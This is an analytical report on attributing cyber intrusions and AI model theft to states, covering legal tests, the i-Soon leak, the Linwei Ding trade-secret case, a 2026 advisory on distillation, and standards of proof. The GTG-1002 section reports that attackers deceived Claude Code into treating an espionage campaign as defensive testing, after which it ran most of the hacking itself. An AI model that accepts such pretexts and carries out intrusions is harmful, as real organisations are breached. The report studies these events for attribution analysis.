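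The middle degrees of state responsibility depend on what officials and attackers told each other, which a victim almost never sees. Evidence for the top three degrees has to link the operators to a government employer, as the Dutch photographs of Cozy Bear's visitors did.

Analysts also use different thresholds for "state-backed". *Cyber red flags*, from the think tank interface, applies the term to everything from "state-encouraged" upwards. Suppose an analyst of incident 5 gives a 10 per cent probability to "ignored" or less, 20 to "encouraged", 20 to "shaped", 10 to "coordinated", 30 to "ordered" and 10 to the three degrees that involve the state's own staff. The probability that the theft was state-backed is then 90 per cent by interface's definition, but the probability that the state ordered it or carried it out is 40 per cent. On the US intelligence scale, the first claim is "very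 likely" and the second is "unlikely".

### The legal tests

International law has fewer categories. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Three routes to attribution matter most for hacking:

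- Article 4 covers state organs, such as an intelligence agency or an army unit. Under Article 7, their official acts count even if the staff exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders, so a state can't escape responsibility by calling its officers rogue.
- Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

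The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini publicly approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the court held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government that secretly buys stolen weights probably hasn't adopted the theft, because it hasn't acknowledged it.

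Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' violations of the laws of war, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place.

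The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a less demanding test in *Tadić* (1999). It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, meaning that the state supported the group and helped to plan or coordinate its general activity. The state did not have to direct each operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use this test for state responsibility and continued to require effective control.

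Suppose a hacking contractor carried out ten intrusions. An intelligence service paid for its tools, met its managers every month and ordered six of the ten. Under *Nicaragua*, the state is responsible for the six. Under *Tadić* it might be responsible for all ten, though it is doubtful whether a test for armed groups fits a software company. *Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution* says that the most advanced states can now identify the machines behind an intrusion without great difficulty, and that part of the remaining problem comes from the "malleability and open-endedness" of the few legal rules.

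A state is legally responsible for an act only if the act is both unlawful and attributable to that state, as Finlay and Payne stress in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and states disagree about when breaking into a computer abroad violates sovereignty. A government could therefore order the theft of a model's weights without breaking any rule that all states accept.

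### i-Soon

In February 2024, someone posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files included contracts, sales material, lists of victims and staff chats.

The files portray a company that competed for government work. According to the New York Times, a local government in south-western China paid i-Soon less than $15,000 for access to a website of Vietnam's traffic police. The security firm SentinelOne found that i-Soon cited earlier break-ins at counterterrorism centres in Pakistan and Afghanistan as references when it bid for work in Xinjiang.

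In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of that ministry or the Ministry of State Security. At other times it hacked on its own initiative and tried to sell what it had stolen. It dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It also trained police staff to hack without its help.

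China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a smear, and no court has tried the defendants. However, the leaked files, which the prosecutors did not write, support the general picture.

Two intrusions by the same staff with the same malware can therefore differ in their legal position and their place on Healey's scale. If a ministry asked for a particular inbox, the intrusion was state-ordered, and Article 8 probably applies. If i-Soon broke in and then looked for a buyer, nobody had instructed it. "State-encouraged" or "state-shaped" would fit better, because the ministries had created the market and supported the company by buying from it.

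Investigators who have identified such a contractor can start from the share of its intrusions that a bureau orders. Suppose that share is 60 per cent, and they then learn that the contractor offered the files from the intrusion under investigation to three different bureaus. It might do that after 5 per cent of ordered intrusions, since those already have a customer, and after 50 per cent of the others. The probability that a bureau ordered this intrusion then falls to 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 13 per cent. The investigators could still correctly call the contractor state-linked, but they would probably be wrong to say that the state ordered the intrusion.

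### Linwei Ding

The case against former Google engineer Linwei Ding depended on a different kind of link to a state, the thief's intention to benefit a government. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

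The trade secrets he took described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take a model's weights, so a company with this knowledge would still have had to build the data centre and train a model.

The dates became the most important evidence:

| Date | What Ding did |
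|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded the files |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, for about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and joined investor meetings for Rongshu |
| By the end of May 2023 | Founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| November 2023 | Circulated slides that cited Chinese government policies on AI, and a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform |
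| December 2023 | Prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, while a Zhisuan memo planned sales to state agencies and universities |

Google learned of Ding's Chinese business only in late December 2023. Earlier that month, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China, which Google discovered by watching video of the entrance. Developer B would want to check badge records in incident 5, but those records are therefore weaker evidence without entrance video.

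In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both crimes require a stolen trade secret. For trade secret theft, prosecutors must also show that the thief meant the secret to profit someone other than its owner, and meant or knew that this would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one.

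Neither crime requires an order from a government. Ding argued that espionage did, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he reasoned that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that the benefit could be merely reputational or strategic. But the benefit had to go to the Chinese government, and it was not enough for Ding to help China as a country or enrich himself.

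On 20 August 2026 Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and upheld those for theft. Most of the evidence about state bodies dated from September to December 2023, months after Ding had finished the uploads for which the jury convicted him of theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations. In Chhabria's words, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Prosecutors had argued that he had this intent from the start.

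On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria described the theft as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property". Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Even if the espionage convictions had survived, they would not have established that China directed the theft, because a thief can act to benefit a government that has never heard of him. Conversely, if an intelligence officer poses as a private headhunter and pays an engineer for documents, the engineer might lack the intent required for an economic espionage conviction even though a state was behind the theft.

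Officials and reporters blurred this distinction. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a senior FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", but the jury did not have to find that. After the acquittal, The Next Web wrote that prosecutors had failed to prove Ding was working for China, which the law never required them to prove.

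An analyst shouldn't take the acquittal as proof that Ding had no such intent either. Someone who put the probability at 70 per cent could accept the ruling, because 70 per cent is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. On the public evidence, an incident record should list the case as a theft by an insider for Chinese companies, including Ding's own, with no known state direction. The talent programme could support the label "state-encouraged" at most, and that is a stretch, because Ding applied after the theft and attracting experts does not necessarily mean encouraging them to steal.

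When a company receives stolen technology, US law may still link the theft to a state. The economic espionage statute defines a foreign government's "instrumentality" broadly enough to include companies that the government substantially owns or controls. The law on foreign states' immunity defines the term more narrowly, so a company's state ties can support an espionage charge without giving it immunity. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the prosecution of the Chinese Pangang companies, which claimed immunity as instrumentalities of a foreign state. In 2021 an appeals court found that they had not shown they qualified, and distinguished the immunity law's definition from the broader one in the espionage statute.

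### The joint advisory

In a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

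For each company, the agencies describe the American models it copied from, the approximate period and the skills it wanted. They don't connect these findings to particular accounts or logs, so an outsider can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the company. The technical part describes general warning signs.

Five of the six accused companies are also among the seven that Anthropic had accused by September, based on its own logs. StepFun is the exception, which suggests that the agencies had some evidence from elsewhere. The agreement on the other five is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the agencies may have relied on those companies' logs.

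The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Scale alone can't establish this, because a company could collect a billion tokens of Claude's answers and still get most of its progress from its own research. The published evidence includes no comparison of how much distillation and the companies' own research contributed.

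#### Models released too late

Some of the dates can't be right. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from 12 named models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed:

| Models on the DeepSeek list | When they came out | DeepSeek models they could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
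| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, the Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | At best the updates of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, or later models |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) at the earliest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

(The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of any OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.)

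The simplest explanation is that the agencies used "V3" for the whole family of models up to V3.2 and ended the period several months too early. They similarly wrote that Gemini 3 Pro helped improve MiniMax's M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. That entry makes sense only if "M2" includes the M2.1 update of that December. Loose use of model names doesn't explain the claim about R1, whose May 2025 update came out more than two months before GPT-5.

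The list for Moonshot looks careless too. It includes "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone download it and train on its answers. Someone may have copied model names from request records without checking them.

The agencies' version 1.0 does not explain the dates, and no correction seems to have followed. The errors cast little doubt on the basic accusation of copying, because Anthropic has published more detailed evidence for it, but they weaken the argument about costs. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, so only the oldest models on the list could have contributed to that model. DeepSeek's report also says the figure excludes earlier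 research and experiments.

DeepSeek has disputed part of the accusation. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model might contain text written by other AI models. This reply covers the original R1 but not the later versions of V3.

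#### What awareness means

The agencies' wording puts the Chinese government at "state-ignored" on Healey's scale, since they don't claim that it ordered, paid for or helped with the copying. If "likely" has its usual meaning in US intelligence, they put the chance that the government knew at 55 to 80 per cent. A government can't direct a campaign it doesn't know about, so on that reading the probability of direction is at most 80 per cent and could be close to zero.

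The agencies write in the summary that the government was likely aware that the six companies extracted the data. In the attribution section, they write that it likely knew the country's AI sector had turned to distillation as a strategy. The second claim requires less evidence, because an official who reads the technology news could know about the practice without knowing of any particular campaign. The agencies give no reason for either claim in these passages.

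It also matters when Chinese officials learned of the copying. Anthropic publicly accused three of the companies in February 2026, and the White House made similar accusations in April. After that, officials certainly knew of the allegations, though not necessarily whether they were true. If they already knew about particular campaigns in late 2024, they have ignored the copying for nearly two years and have had far more opportunity to stop it.

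Otto overstated the claim in CyberScoop by reporting that the agencies found distillation to be a critical part of "China’s AI industrial policy". The agencies wrote about the companies' own strategy, whereas governments set industrial policy.

#### Are the companies acting for the state?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is one argument for treating the companies' conduct as state activity, but it is little evidence that the government directed these campaigns. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, so an intelligence service could demand the distilled data or order a company to collect more. But the law applies to every organisation in China, including AI companies that have never copied anything. It would be in force whether or not the government directed these campaigns, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of direction is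 close to 1. The law is more relevant to what could happen to the data afterwards.

Industrial policy is a better argument. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and state-owned funds have invested in StepFun and Z.AI. Companies that catch up quickly by copying help meet the state's goal, and officials have little reason to ask how they did it. However, rewarding good models is different from rewarding copying. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. If the government had evidence of unlawful copying and did not apply those rules, that would better support the claim that it ignored the copying than the claim that it encouraged it.

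An Atlantic Council paper on neutrality in cyberspace uses four criteria to judge when a country becomes more responsible for attacks on another: how severe, obvious and easy to stop the attacks are, and how long they last. The copying campaigns have gone on for a long time and have been obvious since February. The Chinese government could probably also stop them easily, because its regulators supervise these companies closely. The campaigns score lower on severity, since they injured nobody and disabled no systems.

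However, the companies had enough commercial reasons of their own to copy American models. They compete with one another as well as with American developers, and copying saves money. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, Moonshot was deceiving its own users, as a company might do to look better than its rivals. A state programme to acquire American technology would have had little need to deceive them.

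The public evidence better supports the commercial explanation. A state's awareness of a company's conduct alone meets none of the three legal tests, which require the state to instruct, control or adopt that conduct. A state can be responsible for its own failure to act if it knowingly lets its territory be used to violate another state's rights, but it is doubtful that this covers private companies that break another company's terms of use. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Even if distillation counts as such theft, a state does not support it merely by knowing about it.

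China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the US claims a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry", CNN reported, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them unfounded. The quoted replies do not address what the government knew or whether particular companies ran the accounts.

The US government has its own interests here. It published the advisory in the same month as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, while the treasury secretary was threatening sanctions. The April accusation came shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The timing is a reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false.

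Evidence that a state grant paid for bulk access to Claude, and that officials knew the purpose, would support raising the degree from "ignored" to "shaped". Messages in which officials suggested which model to copy would support "coordinated". The pooled accounts that Anthropic found, which carried several companies' requests, are much weaker evidence, because rival companies can buy access from the same reseller without any official arranging it.

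## Publishing and checking an attribution

Suppose a developer is 70 per cent sure that a particular foreign company ran a pool of accounts that copied the developer's model. That is more than enough to block the accounts and may justify warning other developers, but it would not justify sending the company's managers to prison.

### Standards of proof

Anyone who acts on an attribution can make two mistakes: acting against the wrong party, or leaving the right one alone. Let p be the probability that the attribution is right, W the harm from acting wrongly and M the harm from missing a real culprit. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W from acting and p × M from doing nothing, so acting is better if

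p > W / (W + M)

If blocking an honest customer does a quarter as much harm as leaving a thief connected, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/(10 + 1), or 91 per cent.

| Use | What the accuser has to show | Who can reverse it | Harm if wrong |
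|---|---|---|---|
| A company blocks accounts | That the accounts broke its terms, in its own judgement | The company | A customer loses access |
| An agency issues a warning | No fixed standard | The agency | Damaged reputations, needless precautions |
| A government imposes sanctions | That the target meets a legal test, on evidence that may be secret | The government, or a court that usually defers to it | Frozen assets, lost suppliers, retaliation |
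| A criminal court convicts | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt | The trial judge or a higher court | An innocent person in prison |

A company can block accounts without knowing who is behind them, and much of the advice in a warning doesn't depend on knowing that either. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the joint advisory told developers to alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers and to share intelligence with one another. Developers could follow this advice even if the agencies were wrong about the six companies they named.

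### Sanctions threatened and imposed

On 22 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that if Chinese companies distilling American models crossed the line into theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. CNN quoted the threat in its September 2026 story on the joint advisory, but Bessent had made it seven weeks before the advisory, so he was not responding to the advisory's evidence.

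The US government does not appear to have imposed either penalty for distillation by early December 2026. It has acted against Chinese AI companies on other grounds:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | The State Department sanctions Zhisuan, Linwei Ding's company, and four entities of the start-up investor MiraclePlus | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
| 20 October | The Department of Homeland Security orders federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products | China's government could obtain users' data |
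| 23 November | The Commerce Department puts Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six other companies on the Entity List | They might divert advanced chips |

The advisory also accused DeepSeek and Alibaba, so readers could easily think the last two measures were penalties for copying. The DeepSeek order is about data stored in China, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diverting chips but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, does not say that any of them has done so.

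Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. An analyst quoted in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that US restrictions increasingly rest on presumed risks instead of proven violations. That accurately describes this rule. But the list exists partly to prevent future harm, so a risk-based standard is defensible as long as nobody reports the listing as proof of wrongdoing.

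The October sanctions come closer to a finding of theft. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) covers foreign entities that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not they are linked to a state. The government could therefore use it against Zhisuan despite Ding's acquittal on the economic espionage charges two months earlier. The Act applies only to theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding started uploading files in May 2022, so only the last few months of his uploads count.

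The State Department relied on the criminal investigation of Ding, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions block property in the United States and restrict lending by American banks, according to the Treasury listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. A criminal court would have heard that denial before imposing a penalty. Outsiders may be able to check the denial in Chinese company registers, which list shareholders, although an investor can pay before it is listed.

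China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The story also reports that the Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges.

The government can also use the law against people who deal in stolen secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the law's first use, in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies. A company that knowingly used Developer B's stolen weights might face sanctions even if it had no part in incident 5.

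Sanctions for hacking sometimes assert a state link, but they may leave its degree open. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Shanghai hacker, Yin Kecheng, over a breach of the Treasury's own network and described him as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, according to Willkie's *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities* (2025). That description leaves open whether the ministry ordered the breach. Some targets can be sanctioned without having hacked anyone themselves. The Treasury sanctioned the company Shanghai Heiying because of its connection to its majority owner, Zhou Shuai, whom the Treasury had also sanctioned.

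### Naming the wrong state, and staying silent

In February 1998 intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. A public accusation or a retaliatory attack could have started a conflict over an intrusion Iraq had not carried out.

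A false accusation also leaves the actual attacker free to continue. If the attacker planted the evidence, they learn that the trick works. Any state accused later, including a guilty one, can point to the earlier mistake.

A company that stays silent after an intrusion avoids damaging its reputation with a wrong accusation, but it also withholds information that other companies could use. After incident 5, B could tell other developers that someone had used an account from a certain staffing firm to read B's weight storage. A could then check that firm's accounts, even if B was wrong about every suspect. B therefore has no good reason to delay this warning until it knows who was responsible, though it does have good reason to delay naming a country.

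### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had discovered a hacking campaign run largely through its programming tool, Claude Code. The attackers tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that it was Chinese and state-sponsored.

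According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the operators convinced Claude that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

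Anthropic published very different amounts of evidence for its claims:

| Claim | What Anthropic published | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude did most of the work | A description of each phase and of the decisions left to people | Someone with the session logs |
| About 30 targets, a few of them breached | The types of organisation, without names | The targets |
| The group was Chinese and state-sponsored | The conclusion and the confidence level | Nobody outside, from the published report |

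Security researchers soon objected that the report contained no prompts, logs or indicators such as network addresses, and no explanation of why Anthropic blamed China. The news site BleepingComputer asked the company for technical details and got no answer. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which records corporate controversies, summarises the dispute in *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*.

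A day after publication, Anthropic corrected one error. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect the attribution, but it shows why checking matters, since anyone with the logs could have seen that the original figure was far too high.

Leaving out indicators is partly defensible. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied mostly on free security tools, so fingerprints of their files would also have matched those of many innocent testers. But network addresses and dates would still have helped other companies search their logs. The use of free tools also doesn't justify leaving out reasons for blaming China, some of which Anthropic could probably have described without revealing its methods.

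No outside organisation appears to have published evidence since then that connects GTG-1002 to the Chinese state. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than its original wording, though this may be shorthand. It also reported that every class of attacker it had investigated now works the way GTG-1002 did. So even if that way of working pointed to a well-resourced state in 2025, it would be poor evidence of one now.

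The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it. The company could see the sessions, and the story partly embarrassed it because Claude had done the hacking. An incident record should list the Chinese state link as Anthropic's claim, made with high confidence but without published evidence.

#### A later case with more to check

The September report handled a Russian case better. Anthropic linked a group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report included indicators that security teams can use but gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic also named some of the group's malware and described a Russian-speaking operator who used the handle "JackPoterz".

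Other companies had seen parts of the same activity. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, Microsoft had already described how hackers connected to Midnight Blizzard intercepted hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. The security firm ReversingLabs says it identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report.

This is good corroboration of the hacking, because Microsoft and Anthropic presumably had different data, but weaker corroboration of the Russian link. Anthropic knew of Microsoft's findings and described its own attribution as consistent with public reporting, so the two judgements were not fully independent. The malware samples can't confirm that link either, because a security firm can confirm that a file is malicious without knowing who employs the person using it.

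### Secrecy and disclosure

The best reason for secrecy is to protect a source that is still producing information, such as the security camera through which the Dutch watched Cozy Bear. Victims may have been promised confidentiality, or may fear lawsuits. Publishing a detection method can also make it stop working. If Anthropic published the exact prompt template that exposed a distillation campaign, the distillers would quickly reword it.

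Publishing the evidence for an attribution lets other companies search their logs, which may reveal more victims. It also lets rival experts find mistakes and gives the accused something specific to answer. A company accused of running 5,000 accounts can only issue a general denial if it doesn't know which accounts.

These reasons apply to different items, so an accuser seldom has to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

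- Old network addresses cost little to publish, because attackers have usually abandoned them within months.
- A developer can share current detection rules privately with other developers.
- An accuser can describe secret evidence by type, for instance "an intercepted message" or "a payment record", and state how far the conclusion depends on it.
- An accuser can publish a cryptographic hash of the full case file now and the file years later.

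The last method can't show that the evidence was good, but it does stop the accuser from improving the case afterwards.

### The interests of accusers

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. In its report on GTG-1002, it also argued that the abilities the attackers misused make Claude crucial for defence, which is also a sales argument. Security vendors have products to sell too, and ReversingLabs made its claim about the Russian malware in a blog post that promotes its own data. The US government is in a trade dispute with China, and Steptoe places the DeepSeek order among measures that could serve as leverage in negotiations.

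Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the GTG-1002 report as part of an effort to have open models regulated out of existence. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. According to *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July against the case for sanctions on Chinese AI. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models.

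An accusation is weaker evidence when the accuser gains from making it, but it still counts for something. Suppose a neutral body publishes an accusation in 60 per cent of cases where the suspect is guilty and 5 per cent where it is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 12. A competitor that gains from accusing might publish in 90 per cent of guilty cases and 30 per cent of innocent ones, a ratio of 3. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the neutral body's accusation raises the probability of guilt to 92 per cent and the competitor's raises it to 75 per cent. The competitor's motive matters little if it also publishes evidence that outsiders can confirm.

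The Ding case shows that an accusation can be sound even when bias may have influenced the decision to bring it. At a hearing in April 2025, the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions, because the evidence for them did not depend on the prosecutors' motives.

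### Proposals for independent attribution

When an accuser has a stake in the outcome, one option is to have someone else make the attribution. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that Microsoft commissioned, found that investigators had no common method for judging evidence or scale for expressing confidence. It proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical experts from companies and universities, along with specialists in law and policy. Governments would not be members. The consortium would investigate major attacks at the victims' request and publish its findings for others to review.

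Several objections have force:

- The consortium could not compel anyone to hand over logs, and victims that feared embarrassment would not ask for its help.
- It would lack intercepted messages and human sources, and if governments supplied this material, they could choose which parts to share.
- Many of its experts would come from companies that sell security to victims, so excluding states would not remove every interest.
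- An accused state could ignore it.

Experience with chemical weapons suggests that independent attribution to a state is possible but slow. In April 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used such weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The finding came three years after the attacks, and Syria and Russia rejected it. The investigators had the backing of an organisation of states, which RAND's consortium would lack.

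Nobody has built the consortium that RAND proposed, but several organisations do parts of the work it was meant to do. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates spyware and often publishes its indicators. The CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, founded in 2019, documents attacks and the harm they cause. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, run by a group of research institutions, records who has accused whom. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and industry experts in 2022 but dismissed its members in January 2025.

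In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued instead that international law should require states that publicly accuse other states to give enough evidence for outsiders to corroborate the claim. This would need no new institution, since existing researchers could check the evidence, but states would have to accept a duty that several have resisted.

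For AI developers, the closest thing to an independent investigation so far is the work of METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face intrusion. A standing arrangement could be fairly modest. For example, outside examiners bound to confidentiality could draw 200 accounts at random from the 24,000 in Anthropic's February accusation and compare them with the logs. If all 200 showed the features that Anthropic described, the share of accounts without them would probably be below 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The examiners could publish that figure without revealing any prompts. This would check the grouping of the accounts, but the examiners would need other evidence to confirm which company ran them.

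### What a checkable finding contains

A finding on a series of incidents should have a date, a version number and a list of corrections, so that readers can tell which judgement is current. It should also state who paid for the investigation, what its authors stand to gain, and how the accused replied. For the invented series, and with the invented probabilities used earlier, the main entries might look like this:

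| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case list | Seven incidents at four developers, from eight reports. Two reports describe incident 5. Incident 6 failed, and incident 7 had no known success |
| Links and their strength | Incidents 1 and 2: more than 99 per cent likely to share an actor if only one group has the certificate, 88 per cent if a seller supplies the loader already signed, 43 per cent if that seller is also popular. Incidents 3 and 4: the same poisoned package, with no sign that the attacker singled out either developer. Incidents 5 and 6: the same staffing firm. Incidents 2 and 5: a possible stolen password, not yet checked. Incident 7: no established link |
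| Rejected explanations | A contractor acting alone in incident 5, now below 5 per cent because of incident 6 |
| Explanations still open | For incident 5, criminals (14 to 29 per cent) and a commercial rival (15 to 26 per cent). For the number of incidents, chance |
| Degree of state link | None established. If a state was involved, the evidence does not distinguish an ordered theft from an encouraged one |
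| Probability | 39 to 68 per cent that a state service or its contractor carried out incident 5, depending on how common such attacks are. No figure for the whole series, because nothing yet connects all its parts |
| Confidence | Low |
| What would change the judgement | The items below |

The range of 39 to 68 per cent would be enough for a warning about the staffing firm. It would be too low for sanctions against a state if the government considers a wrongful sanction four times as harmful as a missed one, because the threshold is then 80 per cent.

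The finding should list in advance the observations that would move the estimate, and in which direction:

- If the staffing firm's other 58 clients find similar intrusions, criminals become more likely. If they search properly and find none, deliberate targeting of AI developers does.
- If B receives a ransom demand, or finds its files for sale, the probability of a state service falls.
- If the password used in incident 5 was stored on a machine infected in incident 2, the link between those incidents strengthens.
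- If another developer identifies the loader's certificate in an unrelated criminal case, the link between incidents 1 and 2 weakens.
- If a payment record or message shows that an official requested B's weights before the theft, the degree of state link rises to "coordinated" or "ordered".
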